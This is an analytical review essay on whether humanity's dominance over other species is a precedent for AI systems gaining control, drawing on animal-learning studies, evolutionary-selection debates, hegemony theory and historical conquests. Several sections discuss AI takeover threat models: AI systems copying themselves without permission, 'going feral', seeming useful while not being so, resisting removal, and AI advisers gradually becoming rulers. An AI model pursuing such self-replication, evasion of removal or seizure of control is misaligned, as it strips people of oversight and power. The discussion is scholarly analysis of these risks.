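*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary. To get peanuts from a vending machine in their enclosure, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer back. None of them managed this in three months, though both groups at one point broke off the lid and took the peanuts. The researchers then trained one female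 in each group, and 14 others learned the skill over the next two months. Each of these 14 had watched another chimpanzee succeed at least nine times.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues concluded from the order in which the chimpanzees learned that social learning contributed, though their estimate of its share in the successes ranged from 18.5% to 100%. The researchers also changed the conditions between the two phases by moving the machine to the edge of the enclosure and handing out the peanuts themselves. They do not claim to know whether the chimpanzees copied the actions or picked up simpler cues, such as which objects to use.

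In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) used a box of sugar water that a bee could open only by pushing aside a blue tab and then a red one. In three colonies given access to the box for 36 to 72 hours, no bee opened it. Even the bees trained as demonstrators would not push the blue tab until the researchers temporarily put a reward under it. But five of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging alongside a demonstrator. All five had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, while other demonstrators pushed the tabs separately. A bee that closely followed a squeezing demonstrator was already making much the same movement, so it may have learned without imitating in the human sense.

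These results weaken the claim that humans are uniquely able to learn what they could not invent. They do not show cumulative culture, because neither the chimpanzees nor the bees built up the solution through a series of improvements. In both experiments, humans designed the puzzle and taught the first animal. Wild chimpanzees may have built up techniques through successive improvements on a small scale. According to *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, the primatologist Christophe Boesch argued that they had, based on regional differences in how they crack nuts, gather honey and catch termites, but nobody has directly recorded the history of these techniques.

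If chimpanzees can learn difficult skills from each other, something else must limit how far their culture develops. They may be slow to replace a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, only a small minority of chimpanzees adopted a more efficient way to open a box while their old way still worked, though most switched once the researchers made the old way much harder. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave 167 American children aged three to five a similar choice. Most of those who had first learned the inefficient method switched, although many later went back to it. Humans and chimpanzees may therefore differ in degree on several abilities that together allow improvements to accumulate.

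### One success and no repeats

The evidence counts most clearly against the idea that individual reasoning alone was enough. The Polar Inuit could not recreate tools they remembered. Human power over other species also grew enormously during the last 10,000 years, while human brains changed little and knowledge, population size and organisation changed a great deal. Comparing humans across this period holds biology roughly constant, which a comparison with chimpanzees cannot do. But it explains only how human power grew once people had cumulative culture. Exceptional individual intelligence may still have been necessary to develop that culture.

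This kind of evidence cannot show whether culture or cooperation mattered more, because people need to tolerate and teach each other to pass on much knowledge, and large groups need shared rules, which are part of culture. It is also hard to tell whether teaching was a cause or a consequence of cumulative culture, a question *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* considers.

Intelligence also evolved together with culture. Boyd and colleagues suggest that a growing stock of useful knowledge favoured bigger brains to store and use it, which may explain why human brains grew so quickly over the last 500,000 years. In a possible parallel, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos solved problems better than Bornean ones, whose species is more solitary in the wild. This fits the idea that species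 with more chances to learn from others evolve greater intelligence, though two species are a very small sample.

In the species argument, "superior cognitive abilities" does not fully explain why humans dominate unless the phrase includes what people learn from each other and do together. AI systems could acquire some of this from humans without having to develop it themselves.

Experiments can establish that humans differ from other species in some way, but not that the difference caused humans to dominate, because only one species has reached this kind of dominance. Humans differ from chimpanzees in language, hands, posture, length of childhood, use of fire and much else, and any of these might have been necessary. Researchers would need several species that had become dominant independently to see what they had in common. The Neanderthals are the closest to a second case. They had brains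 about as large as those of modern humans, made tools and used fire, but they never spread beyond Eurasia. They died out around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had arrived, so nobody can know what they would have achieved with more time.

If cumulative culture is so useful, its rarity among social primates needs explaining. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* discusses this as the "Why not baboons?" question. One possible answer comes from a computer model in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*. In the model, social learning took hold only among agents in a middle range of ability, because less able agents produced little worth copying and more able agents had little need to copy. Human ancestors may have entered that range while baboons did not, but researchers cannot rule out luck because they have only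 one success to study.

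## Whether the argument carries over from species to AI systems

The species argument uses what happened between humans and other animals as a precedent for what could happen between AI systems and humans. Written out in steps, it looks like this:

1. Humans control the fate of other species.
2. They have this control because of certain abilities.
3. AI systems will exceed humans in those abilities.
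4. AI systems will pursue aims that humans do not set.
5. So humans could lose control of their own fate to AI systems.

This argument concludes only that humans *could* lose control. AI Impacts concludes that they will, but that would follow only if greater ability reliably brought control, and human dominance is a single case. The AI Impacts version also omits the premise about aims, which Ngo includes. Without that premise the argument fails, because a machine could outdo people at everything and still do only what they asked.

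### Which abilities led to control

Humans have firm control over large animals and livestock but weak control over insects and microbes. This exception offers little comfort, because humans are large animals that breed slowly, and software that copied itself would be more like the microbes.

It is harder to say which abilities gave humans their control. AI Impacts points out that more intelligent animals do not generally dominate less intelligent ones, as with elephants and moths. Calculators are likewise better than people at arithmetic but have no power over them. A defender of the argument can answer that the relevant abilities lead to dominance only past a threshold, which humans crossed when their knowledge began to accumulate and which elephants never reached. But humans are already past that threshold. An AI system that was better at accumulating knowledge might therefore have an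 advantage over humans more like that of a rich, well-armed society over a poor one than that of humans over chimpanzees, and the history of conquest would then be a better guide than biology.

Katja Grace, who was main author on the AI Impacts entry, made a related objection in her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She argued that human power comes largely from people sharing and accumulating discoveries, so a genius in the Stone Age could do far less than an average person in America today. A machine more intelligent than any one person would not automatically be more powerful than humanity with its libraries, factories and armies. This is a good objection to the idea that one very intelligent machine must overpower humanity, but the argument could still hold if AI systems can share and accumulate discoveries as humans did, which in some respects they could do more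 easily.

### Copying, sharing and speed

People pass on knowledge slowly. Hendrycks (2023) notes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that producing a fully functioning adult takes about 20 years of schooling and parenting. A program's owner can copy it, along with everything it has learned, in far less time.

In Henrich's model of toolmaking, exact copying would set both α, a typical copy's shortfall, and β, the variation between copies, to zero. Skill would then never decline, even in a population of one, so AI systems with a backup would not lose a technique as the Polar Inuit lost the kayak. But skill would never improve either, because all improvement in the model comes from lucky errors. A population of identical AI systems would need another source of new ideas, such as further training, deliberate experiments or contact with systems of a different design.

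The groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment did best when they were only partly connected, which kept them trying different things. This is another reason to doubt that a million copies of an AI system would invent as much as a million inventors. Hendrycks also stresses variety, expecting many different AI systems and citing Condorcet's jury theorem, on which a large group can judge a question more accurately than a single expert. But the theorem assumes that members err independently, and copies of one system will often make the same mistake. Exact copying therefore helps AI systems keep and spread knowledge much more than it helps them invent.

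Hendrycks writes that human brains can maintain only around 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while AI systems could cooperate through thousands or millions. He also expects AI to have an enormous advantage in speed. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days for every second the person took. This figure comes from comparing computer chips with neurons, which is a poor measure of how fast a whole system thinks, as it was in Carlsmith's similar comparison. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a much lower figure, roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At that rate, the machine would have less than two minutes for every second the person took. He adds that the response time of the physical world may hold such a system back. For example, a drug trial in mice cannot finish until the mice have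 had time to respond.

### How many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate of the numbers in 2022 to support the thesis of Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*. He relied on a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI system. Training takes vastly more computation than running the finished system, so the computers that trained it could afterwards run a great many copies:

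copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

Suppose that training an AI system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. The compute used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million, which *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* puts at about 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

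Nobody could check either input in 2022, because no such system existed. If the estimate of the computation needed to run one copy is off by a factor of ten, so is the answer. Amodei expects millions of instances on the computing clusters projected for about 2027. Because they would work faster than people, they could match the working hours of tens or hundreds of millions of people. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, explained in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* that hardware limits the number of copies, because software can be copied freely but each extra copy needs a machine to run on. Whoever owns the data centres can therefore influence the size of the AI population, at least while people own them.

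Adding up copies also assumes they would all be on the same side. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best systems, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. Copies of one system might coordinate easily because each could predict what the others would do, but systems from rival companies might not, and some might side with humans.

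Human dominance did not require unity. Human groups kept fighting one another while they displaced other large animals, and no single body decided what humanity would do. Gorillas lost out to people who were mostly not thinking about them. A divided AI population could do the same to humans, although humans could bargain with one AI system against another, which gorillas could not do with people.

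### People with tools of their own

Unlike chimpanzees, which never had human technology to use against humans, people facing a hostile AI system would have everything they had built, including other AI systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise this objection to the comparison with species in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people today differ little in biology from people of the distant past and owe their far greater power to knowledge and tools. If AI is another such tool, its progress makes humans more powerful too, so it is wrong to compare an unaided human with a superintelligent machine.

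The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar point about extinction in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Early humans wiped out large animals that had neither their intelligence nor their technology, he writes, whereas AI systems that escaped human control would have to compete with AI systems still under human control.

This is a strong objection to the comparison with chimpanzees, but it holds only while people still contribute to the partnership. Hendrycks grants that mixed groups of humans and AI systems may do better at first because of their variety. Once machines are better at every mental task, he expects humans to help about as much as toddlers would help a jury of adults. An army that waited for human approval might then lose to one that didn't, which would give it a reason to stop waiting.

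How well the tools objection holds up also depends on whether AI systems keep pursuing their owners' aims. Unlike a spear, an AI agent might change sides, and if the defenders are running the same system as the attackers, the same fault could affect both. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat this as a basic feature of AI populations, because instances that share weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and infrastructure can all fail at once.

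### Natural selection or breeding

One reason to expect AI systems to develop aims of their own is that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any objective. Boudry is unconvinced, writing in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this reasoning rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Hendrycks argues that natural selection could also produce such aims, even if AI systems never reason about their own survival.

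The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions involves genes. Hendrycks illustrates them with web browsers. Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many websites, users left it, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the technology behind its rival, Chrome.

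Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet the same conditions, because companies will adapt them for different purposes, base new versions on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds. Some traits that help a system spread will benefit its users, but others will not. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as a useful one. A system that a firm cannot easily remove from its operations will outlast one that is easier to replace. An AI agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one forbidden to break it. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, by which he means only that they spread the system at the expense of others, with or without any intent.

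Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so many breeds became meek and obedient. The traits that selection produces depend on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to build, release and discard. Engineers also make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas freely between projects, whereas natural selection mostly works by small steps within separate lines of descent.

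Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domestication would make AI systems safe. An army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that human societies could be in grave danger if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". Pigs show how much human supervision can matter, since they are tame on farms but destructive where they run wild.

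In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels make much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. They think current methods are moving towards ecosystem scenarios. In passages that Boudry quotes, they object that farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect whether people could control them, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which narrows the gap in intelligence that lets humans stay in control.

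Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than human grandmasters but are no harder to control. The example shows that ability alone does not produce a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about systems that can plan in the wider world because, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects anything beyond the game.

The two sides also disagree about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues argue that thousands of users and criminals selecting for different things look more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry compares these users to medieval farmers, who bred crops without any central plan, and argues that varied preferences make it less likely that every AI system will turn out selfish. He adds that if a criminal breeds a harmful system, the harm comes from a human intention, as it does with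 addictive cigarettes. If so, the danger is that some humans gain power over others, rather than that AI gains power over humans.

### What a simulated market produced

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection could produce a trait that nobody had asked for. The researchers gave groups of 20 AI agents arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. The agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, which received an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

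In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. A third group had no payments, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
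|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for tokens ruined the answers, because the model needs to write out its working to get hard sums right. By the end, instructions in that market included "You are a silent calculator". No agent was scheming, since none knew the payment rules or received any feedback. If anything, the random group became more accurate, so the copying process itself does not explain the collapse in accuracy.

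The experiment makes the comparison with domestication less reassuring, because humans set the payment rules and controlled all reproduction, yet the rules bred useless agents. But the agents did not become selfish in any sense that threatens people, and a customer who checked the answers would have noticed the problem at once. Pilgrim and colleagues also used a single model and chose a task in which they already knew that accuracy and length were correlated. Their result supports a limited version of Hendrycks's claim, that markets select for what buyers pay for and may eliminate qualities buyers do not measure, but it provides no evidence that markets breed agents that seek power.

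Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission in experiments, which they see as a possible step towards uncontrolled evolution but not yet an example of it. Rana and Singh say in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators cannot act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), Bryson would rather drop the language of evolution altogether, because people who engineer a system bear a responsibility for it that nobody bears for true evolution.

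If some AI systems did go feral, Müller and colleagues expect that imperfect attempts to remove them would select for the ones that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites depend on their hosts and would usually die out with them, so this precedent applies to AI systems only as long as they need people.

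### Partners and strangers

Many species neither dominate nor fight one another. Bees feed on flowers and pollinate them, which biologists call mutualism because both sides gain. Butler thought in 1863 that machines might treat humans kindly because they would depend on humans to exist. Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to find out when that would be true.

In the model, each AI instance either spends some of its resources helping people or spends them all copying itself. Helping makes the human population larger or more capable, which can benefit every AI lineage, including those that didn't help. The helpful lineages have fewer resources left for copying themselves, so they lose ground to the others. Dependence on humans is therefore not enough to make AI systems helpful.

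The outcome can change if people repair AI systems after a failure and favour the ones that helped them. Because a single fault can strike a whole lineage, a record of helping people works like insurance. This requires that people can tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones accurately enough, and that the AI systems still need people for repairs. Once AI systems can do enough of their own repairs, selection favours systems that don't help people at all, even if people judge perfectly.

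Lo and Zhao find several ways for the arrangement to break down. Judging AI systems takes effort but benefits everyone, so people are tempted to leave it to others. If judgement is imperfect, heavy penalties can favour systems that only appear helpful. Selection may also favour systems that help people, but too little for humans to survive. More reassuringly, AI systems in the model that cannot repair themselves cannot drive humanity to extinction, because they decline along with the people who maintain them. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured how quickly real AI systems are becoming independent of human upkeep.

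*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) also treats mutualism as conditional. In its model, the terms for mutual benefit have the greatest influence on both coexistence and domination, and inequality between the parties contributes most to conflict.

Humans and AI systems might also merge. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that humans and their AI devices could begin to evolve as a unit if parents passed copies of the devices on to their children. OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, quoted by AI Impacts, wrote in 2017 that some kind of merger was probably the best case, since he expected two species that both wanted to be dominant to come into conflict. A merger might still leave one partner without a say. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from free-living bacteria, but now have only a few dozen genes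 of their own and cannot live outside a cell.

Most species are indifferent to one another. This is harmless when they need different things, as elephants and moths do, but a farmer who drains a marsh harms the frogs living there even if he has no interest in them. AI systems with no interest in humans would likewise be dangerous if they needed a large share of the land and energy that humans use.

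### The versions that remain

Greater intelligence does not by itself bring control. It did not give humans control for most of their history, and machines already outdo people at particular mental tasks without controlling people.

A collective version of the argument does carry over. AI systems that could keep, share and add to knowledge better than all of humanity with its tools would have the kind of advantage over humans that, according to the cultural explanation, humans have over other animals. For humans to lose control, many of these systems would also have to pursue aims contrary to human ones, and the systems still loyal to people would have to be too weak to stop them. The comparison with other species gives no reason to think that likely, because no other species designed humans or chose which humans would reproduce.

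The evolutionary version does not depend on superhuman intelligence. Bacteria evade human control without it, and Müller and colleagues warn that evolving AI systems could be dangerous long before they matched human thinking. The argument does assume that some AI systems will copy themselves, with variations, faster than people can remove them. To threaten humanity's control over its future, rather than cause a lasting nuisance like malware, these systems would also have to survive without human maintenance.

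AI systems could displace humans without being hostile to them, just as humans displaced other animals mostly while pursuing other goals. For this to happen, AI systems would have to compete with people for things people cannot do without, and people would have to be unable or unwilling to restrain them. If people keep control of what AI systems are used for, the remaining danger is that some people will use them against others, and the closest precedents for that come from relations between human societies.

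## National hegemony and conquest in the historical record

Hegemony is the leadership of one state over others that remain formally independent. It rests on superior resources and some degree of consent. Scholars devised the concept to describe relations between human societies. In the Suez crisis of 1956, for example, Britain and France invaded Egypt to retake the Suez Canal, and the United States pressed them to withdraw, mainly by refusing to support the falling pound. Britain kept its government and army but could not carry on a war that Washington opposed. Conquest goes further, because the conqueror takes over the government itself.

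### What makes a state a hegemon

In *Hegemony*, Schmidt finds two main ideas in scholars' definitions of the term: overwhelming material power and the exercise of leadership over others. A state can have that power without leading. Between the world wars, the United States had by far the largest economy, but it stayed out of the League of Nations and left others to manage the world's crises.

The American political scientist Robert Gilpin treated material power as the main basis of hegemony. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he assumed that states weigh costs against benefits. A state that grows stronger expands its territory or influence until further expansion would cost more than it brings in, and the strongest state sets the rules for the rest. But the dominant state's advantages spread to other states, and the cost of defending its position tends to rise faster than its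 income. Eventually the rules no longer match the distribution of power, and in Gilpin's account a great war has usually decided which state sets the new ones.

The political scientist Daniel Nexon writes in *On American Hegemony, Part III* (Lawyers, Guns & Money) that many accounts of a state's rise to hegemony begin with an innovation that other states take time to copy. Examples are Britain's industrial capitalism and the Mongols' way of fighting, which combined light armour, compound bows and superb horsemanship. The armies the Mongols met were often completely unequipped to deal with it.

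The economist Charles Kindleberger was more interested in what a leading state does for others. He argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because Britain could no longer take responsibility for the world economy and the United States would not. He thought some country had to keep its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, go on lending abroad in bad years, and lend to banks in a panic. Economists call such services public goods, which *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* defines as goods that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Small countries are tempted to leave these services to others, but a very large economy may gain enough from stability to provide them alone.

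The political scientist Robert Keohane named this line of thought "hegemonic stability theory" in 1980, although he did not agree with it, as Cohen recounts in *International Political Economy* (2008). In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that international institutions make bargaining easier and help governments see whether others are keeping their promises. Governments find it easier to maintain such institutions than to create them, so cooperation could continue after the hegemon that started it had declined. Events seemed to support him. The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, which many people took as the start of its decline as leader, yet governments went on cutting tariffs under the trade agreement they had signed in 1947. But *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity* describes the supposed American decline of the 1970s as a misperception shared by both sides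 of the debate. If the United States was still dominant, the survival of these institutions could not show that they would outlast a hegemon.

A fourth account comes from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist who wrote in a Fascist prison from 1929 to 1935. He used "hegemony" for the way a ruling class governs mainly by consent, spread through schools, churches and newspapers, with force held in reserve. The Canadian political scientist Robert Cox applied the idea to states in the early 1980s. He considered a state hegemonic only if others broadly accepted its order as serving them too, which takes ideas and institutions as well as wealth and weapons. He dated American hegemony from 1945 to about 1965. The United States remained the strongest state long afterwards, so by Gilpin's material test its hegemony had declined much less.

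In *Hegemony studies 3.0* (2019), G. John Ikenberry and Nexon describe a newer wave of research on the politics inside a hegemonic order. A hegemon makes rules but is also bound by them, which changes its domestic politics. Nexon gives the example of Japan, whose firms had better access to American markets than American firms had to Japanese ones. The bargain kept Japan loyal on security, but by the 1980s Japan's economy looked likely to overtake America's. Nexon also stresses that most order arises through self-interest and improvisation, without a grand design. Human dominance over other animals was also mostly unplanned.

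### When a challenger catches up

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958), the founding text of power transition theory, that peace is more secure when one state is much stronger than the rest. Many diplomats and scholars had long believed the opposite, that states keep the peace by balancing one another's strength. Organski pictured states as a pyramid with one dominant power at the top. While that power is far ahead, a challenger cannot win a war against it, and it does not need to fight one. The danger comes when a large state industrialises and draws level. If the rising state is content with the existing rules, power may change hands peacefully, but if it resents them, war becomes likely.

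Organski traced a state's power to the size of its population, the productivity of its economy and its government's ability to use both. The 2026 preprint *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* argues that AI could change how quickly states build these capacities.

Germany before 1914 is the standard example of a violent transition, and the United States and Britain are the standard peaceful one. By the late nineteenth century, Nexon recounts, the British government knew it could not meet all its commitments. It conceded much of the western hemisphere to the United States, gave up any robust plan to defend Canada, and eventually stopped counting the American fleet among those the Royal Navy had to outmatch.

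The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Critics dispute which cases belong on the list, and 16 is a small sample for estimating a rate. It is also hard to measure how dissatisfied a challenger is before it acts. According to research by Steven Ward and Stacie Goddard, cited by Nexon, Japan became more hostile to the existing order between the wars partly because the established powers marginalised it, some of them out of racism. Japan's dissatisfaction therefore resulted partly from the rivalry it is supposed to explain.

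Hegemons can also lose power without any rival overtaking them. In explaining Spain's decline in the seventeenth century, Nexon points to the Protestant Reformation, a Dutch revolt that foreign Calvinists helped to sustain, and uprisings in Portugal and Catalonia in 1640 against the cost of Spain's wars. Spain put down the Catalan uprising but lost Portugal. Historians often describe the decline as a defeat by France, which in Nexon's view leaves out these religious conflicts and revolts.

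### How to measure a state's power

The simplest measure of national power is a state's share of world economic output. Political scientists have also made heavy use of the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), devised in the 1960s and 1970s by J. David Singer and colleagues at the Correlates of War project. It is the average of a state's share of six world totals:

CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel output + energy use + military spending + military personnel) ÷ 6

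Both are gross measures, which count what a country has without subtracting what it needs to feed, govern and defend its people. A country with many poor farmers may produce a great deal and have little left over for a navy. The political scientist Michael Beckley therefore proposed a net measure in 2018, in which output per head serves as a rough indicator of how much a country can spare:

net power = output × output per head

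Output is population multiplied by output per head, so this equals population multiplied by the *square* of output per head. Output per head therefore counts for much more than population.

The two approaches can give very different results, as they do for Britain and China in the nineteenth century. The Globalist's *12 Facts on China’s Economic History* (2014) puts China's economy in 1820 at six times the size of Britain's. The table uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, in international dollars at 1990 prices. The last two columns show which country was ahead on each measure, and by how much.

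| Year | Output, China | Output, Britain | Per head, China | Per head, Britain | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | $229 billion | $36 billion | $600 | $1,706 | China, 6.3 times | China, 2.2 times |
| 1850 | $247 billion | $63 billion | $600 | $2,330 | China, 3.9 times | about equal |
| 1870 | $190 billion | $100 billion | $530 | $3,190 | China, 1.9 times | Britain, 3.2 times |

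Britain had by then beaten China in two wars. In the First Opium War (1839–42) it forced the Qing government to cede Hong Kong and open five ports to trade, and in the Second (1856–60) British and French troops occupied Beijing. A prediction based on output alone would have been wrong both times. The net measure is more accurate for the second war, but on these figures China was still somewhat ahead during the first. Britain won that war largely because its warships and steamers could attack anywhere along the coast and up the Yangzi, an advantage that neither measure includes.

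Squaring output per head also magnifies any error in it. Other estimates put mid-century Chinese output per head at about a fifth of Britain's. With Maddison's populations, that would turn the tie of 1850 into a British lead of about 1.6 to one. The Chinese figures are uncertain enough for such errors to matter. In *China's GDP*, Solar showed that one prominent set of estimates implied that the Chinese government spent over 35% of national output in the early Ming period, whereas European governments rarely spent more than 10% in peacetime before the twentieth century. In their reply, *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry, Guan and Li defended their dating of China's decline but acknowledged that their Chinese figures were less certain than those for modern Europe and North America.

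### British and American leadership

Britain led with only about 9% of the world's output in 1870, on Maddison's figures. Its strength lay in trade, finance and the navy. In the 20 years after the Great Exhibition of 1851, according to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, output per head grew by 2.06% a year, the country's fastest sustained rate until then, and the volume of exports tripled. From 1889 the government aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two combined. But Britain never had such a lead on land, and it always faced powers of comparable strength in Europe.

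The American economy outgrew Britain's in the early 1870s, but the United States did not take over Britain's role until the 1940s. It came out of the Second World War with most of the world's monetary gold and, until 1949, the only nuclear weapons. In 1950 it produced about 27% of world output. It helped found the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, and it stationed troops in Europe and Japan with their governments' agreement. But the Soviet Union and its allies stayed outside this order, so Nexon thinks American hegemony became truly global only after the Cold War.

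Estimates of how strong the United States is today depend on the measure. In 2024 its economy was about 1.6 times the size of China's at market exchange rates, but China's was about 1.3 times as large after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. CINC put China ahead as early as 2007, with about 20% of world capability to America's 14%, when few military analysts thought China was the stronger power. Beckley's formula still puts the United States ahead in 2024, by about ten to one at market rates and 2.4 to one after the price adjustment. The United States also accounted for about 37% of the world's military spending that year, compared with about 12% for China.

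These figures measure resources, which do not automatically confer leadership. *Influence and Hegemony* (2017) says that academics and policymakers still regard the United States as the source of the world's dominant values and a model for others. That claim is about consent, which figures for output and aircraft carriers cannot establish.

### Three conquests by small forces

These measures would not have predicted some of the most famous conquests in history. In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo used three of these conquests to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can occasionally take over a large part of the world. He is not a historian, and he invited corrections.

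Hernán Cortés sailed for Mexico in 1519 with 508 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses, according to HistoryNet. The Aztec empire had a population of several million. Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in his capital, Tenochtitlan, and tried to rule through him. In mid-1520 the inhabitants rose up and drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and the city fell that August.

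Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men, during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and captured him. He gave orders through his prisoner for months, then killed him and ruled through other Inca nobles. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital, Cuzco.

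Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its most important ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He had no help from epidemics, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo reports that Albuquerque had carried out the plan by 1513.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He suggests that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because Spain and Portugal had been practising on the Canary Islands and the African coast for generations. The invaders won despite poor information and infighting. He concludes that an AI system might likewise not need miraculous technology to take over. He imagines a war in which one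 side has AI advisers, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers of the winning side.

### The dispute over Kokotajlo's cases

Historians of the conquest would first point out that black and native fighters vastly outnumbered the few hundred Spaniards they fought alongside, as Restall emphasises in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Many native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. In a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), Restall attributes most of the outcome to disease, native disunity and steel swords, and thinks Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one had been missing. Guns mattered much less, because powder got wet in the tropics and a soldier was lucky to fire one shot before he had to use his gun as a club.

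The Spaniards' most important allies were the Tlaxcalans, whose state had held out against the Aztecs for decades. When the Spaniards arrived in September 1519, the Tlaxcalans fought them, then joined them. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, writes that the Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, a safe refuge and knowledge of how the Aztecs fought. He explains that they took the risk because a victorious city in central Mexico normally taxed the losers and left them to run their own affairs, so they had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain was starting to impose.

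This fits Kokotajlo's observation that local rulers often misjudged the invaders, but offers a different reason. The Tlaxcalans relied on sound experience that did not apply to newcomers from another continent, so the Spaniards had less need to outwit them. This explanation also helps answer why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' quarrels instead, which puzzled Kokotajlo. The Tlaxcalans did use the Spaniards, and they got the result they wanted when Tenochtitlan fell. They lost control of what came next, although they kept some self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century.

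Kokotajlo plays down the role of disease. He points out that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after the Spaniards had fled the city, and that it killed their allies too. Albuquerque succeeded without help from disease. This argument is stronger for Mexico than for Peru, where many historians think an epidemic killed the previous emperor and so brought on the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he had since read more history and his overall opinion had not changed.

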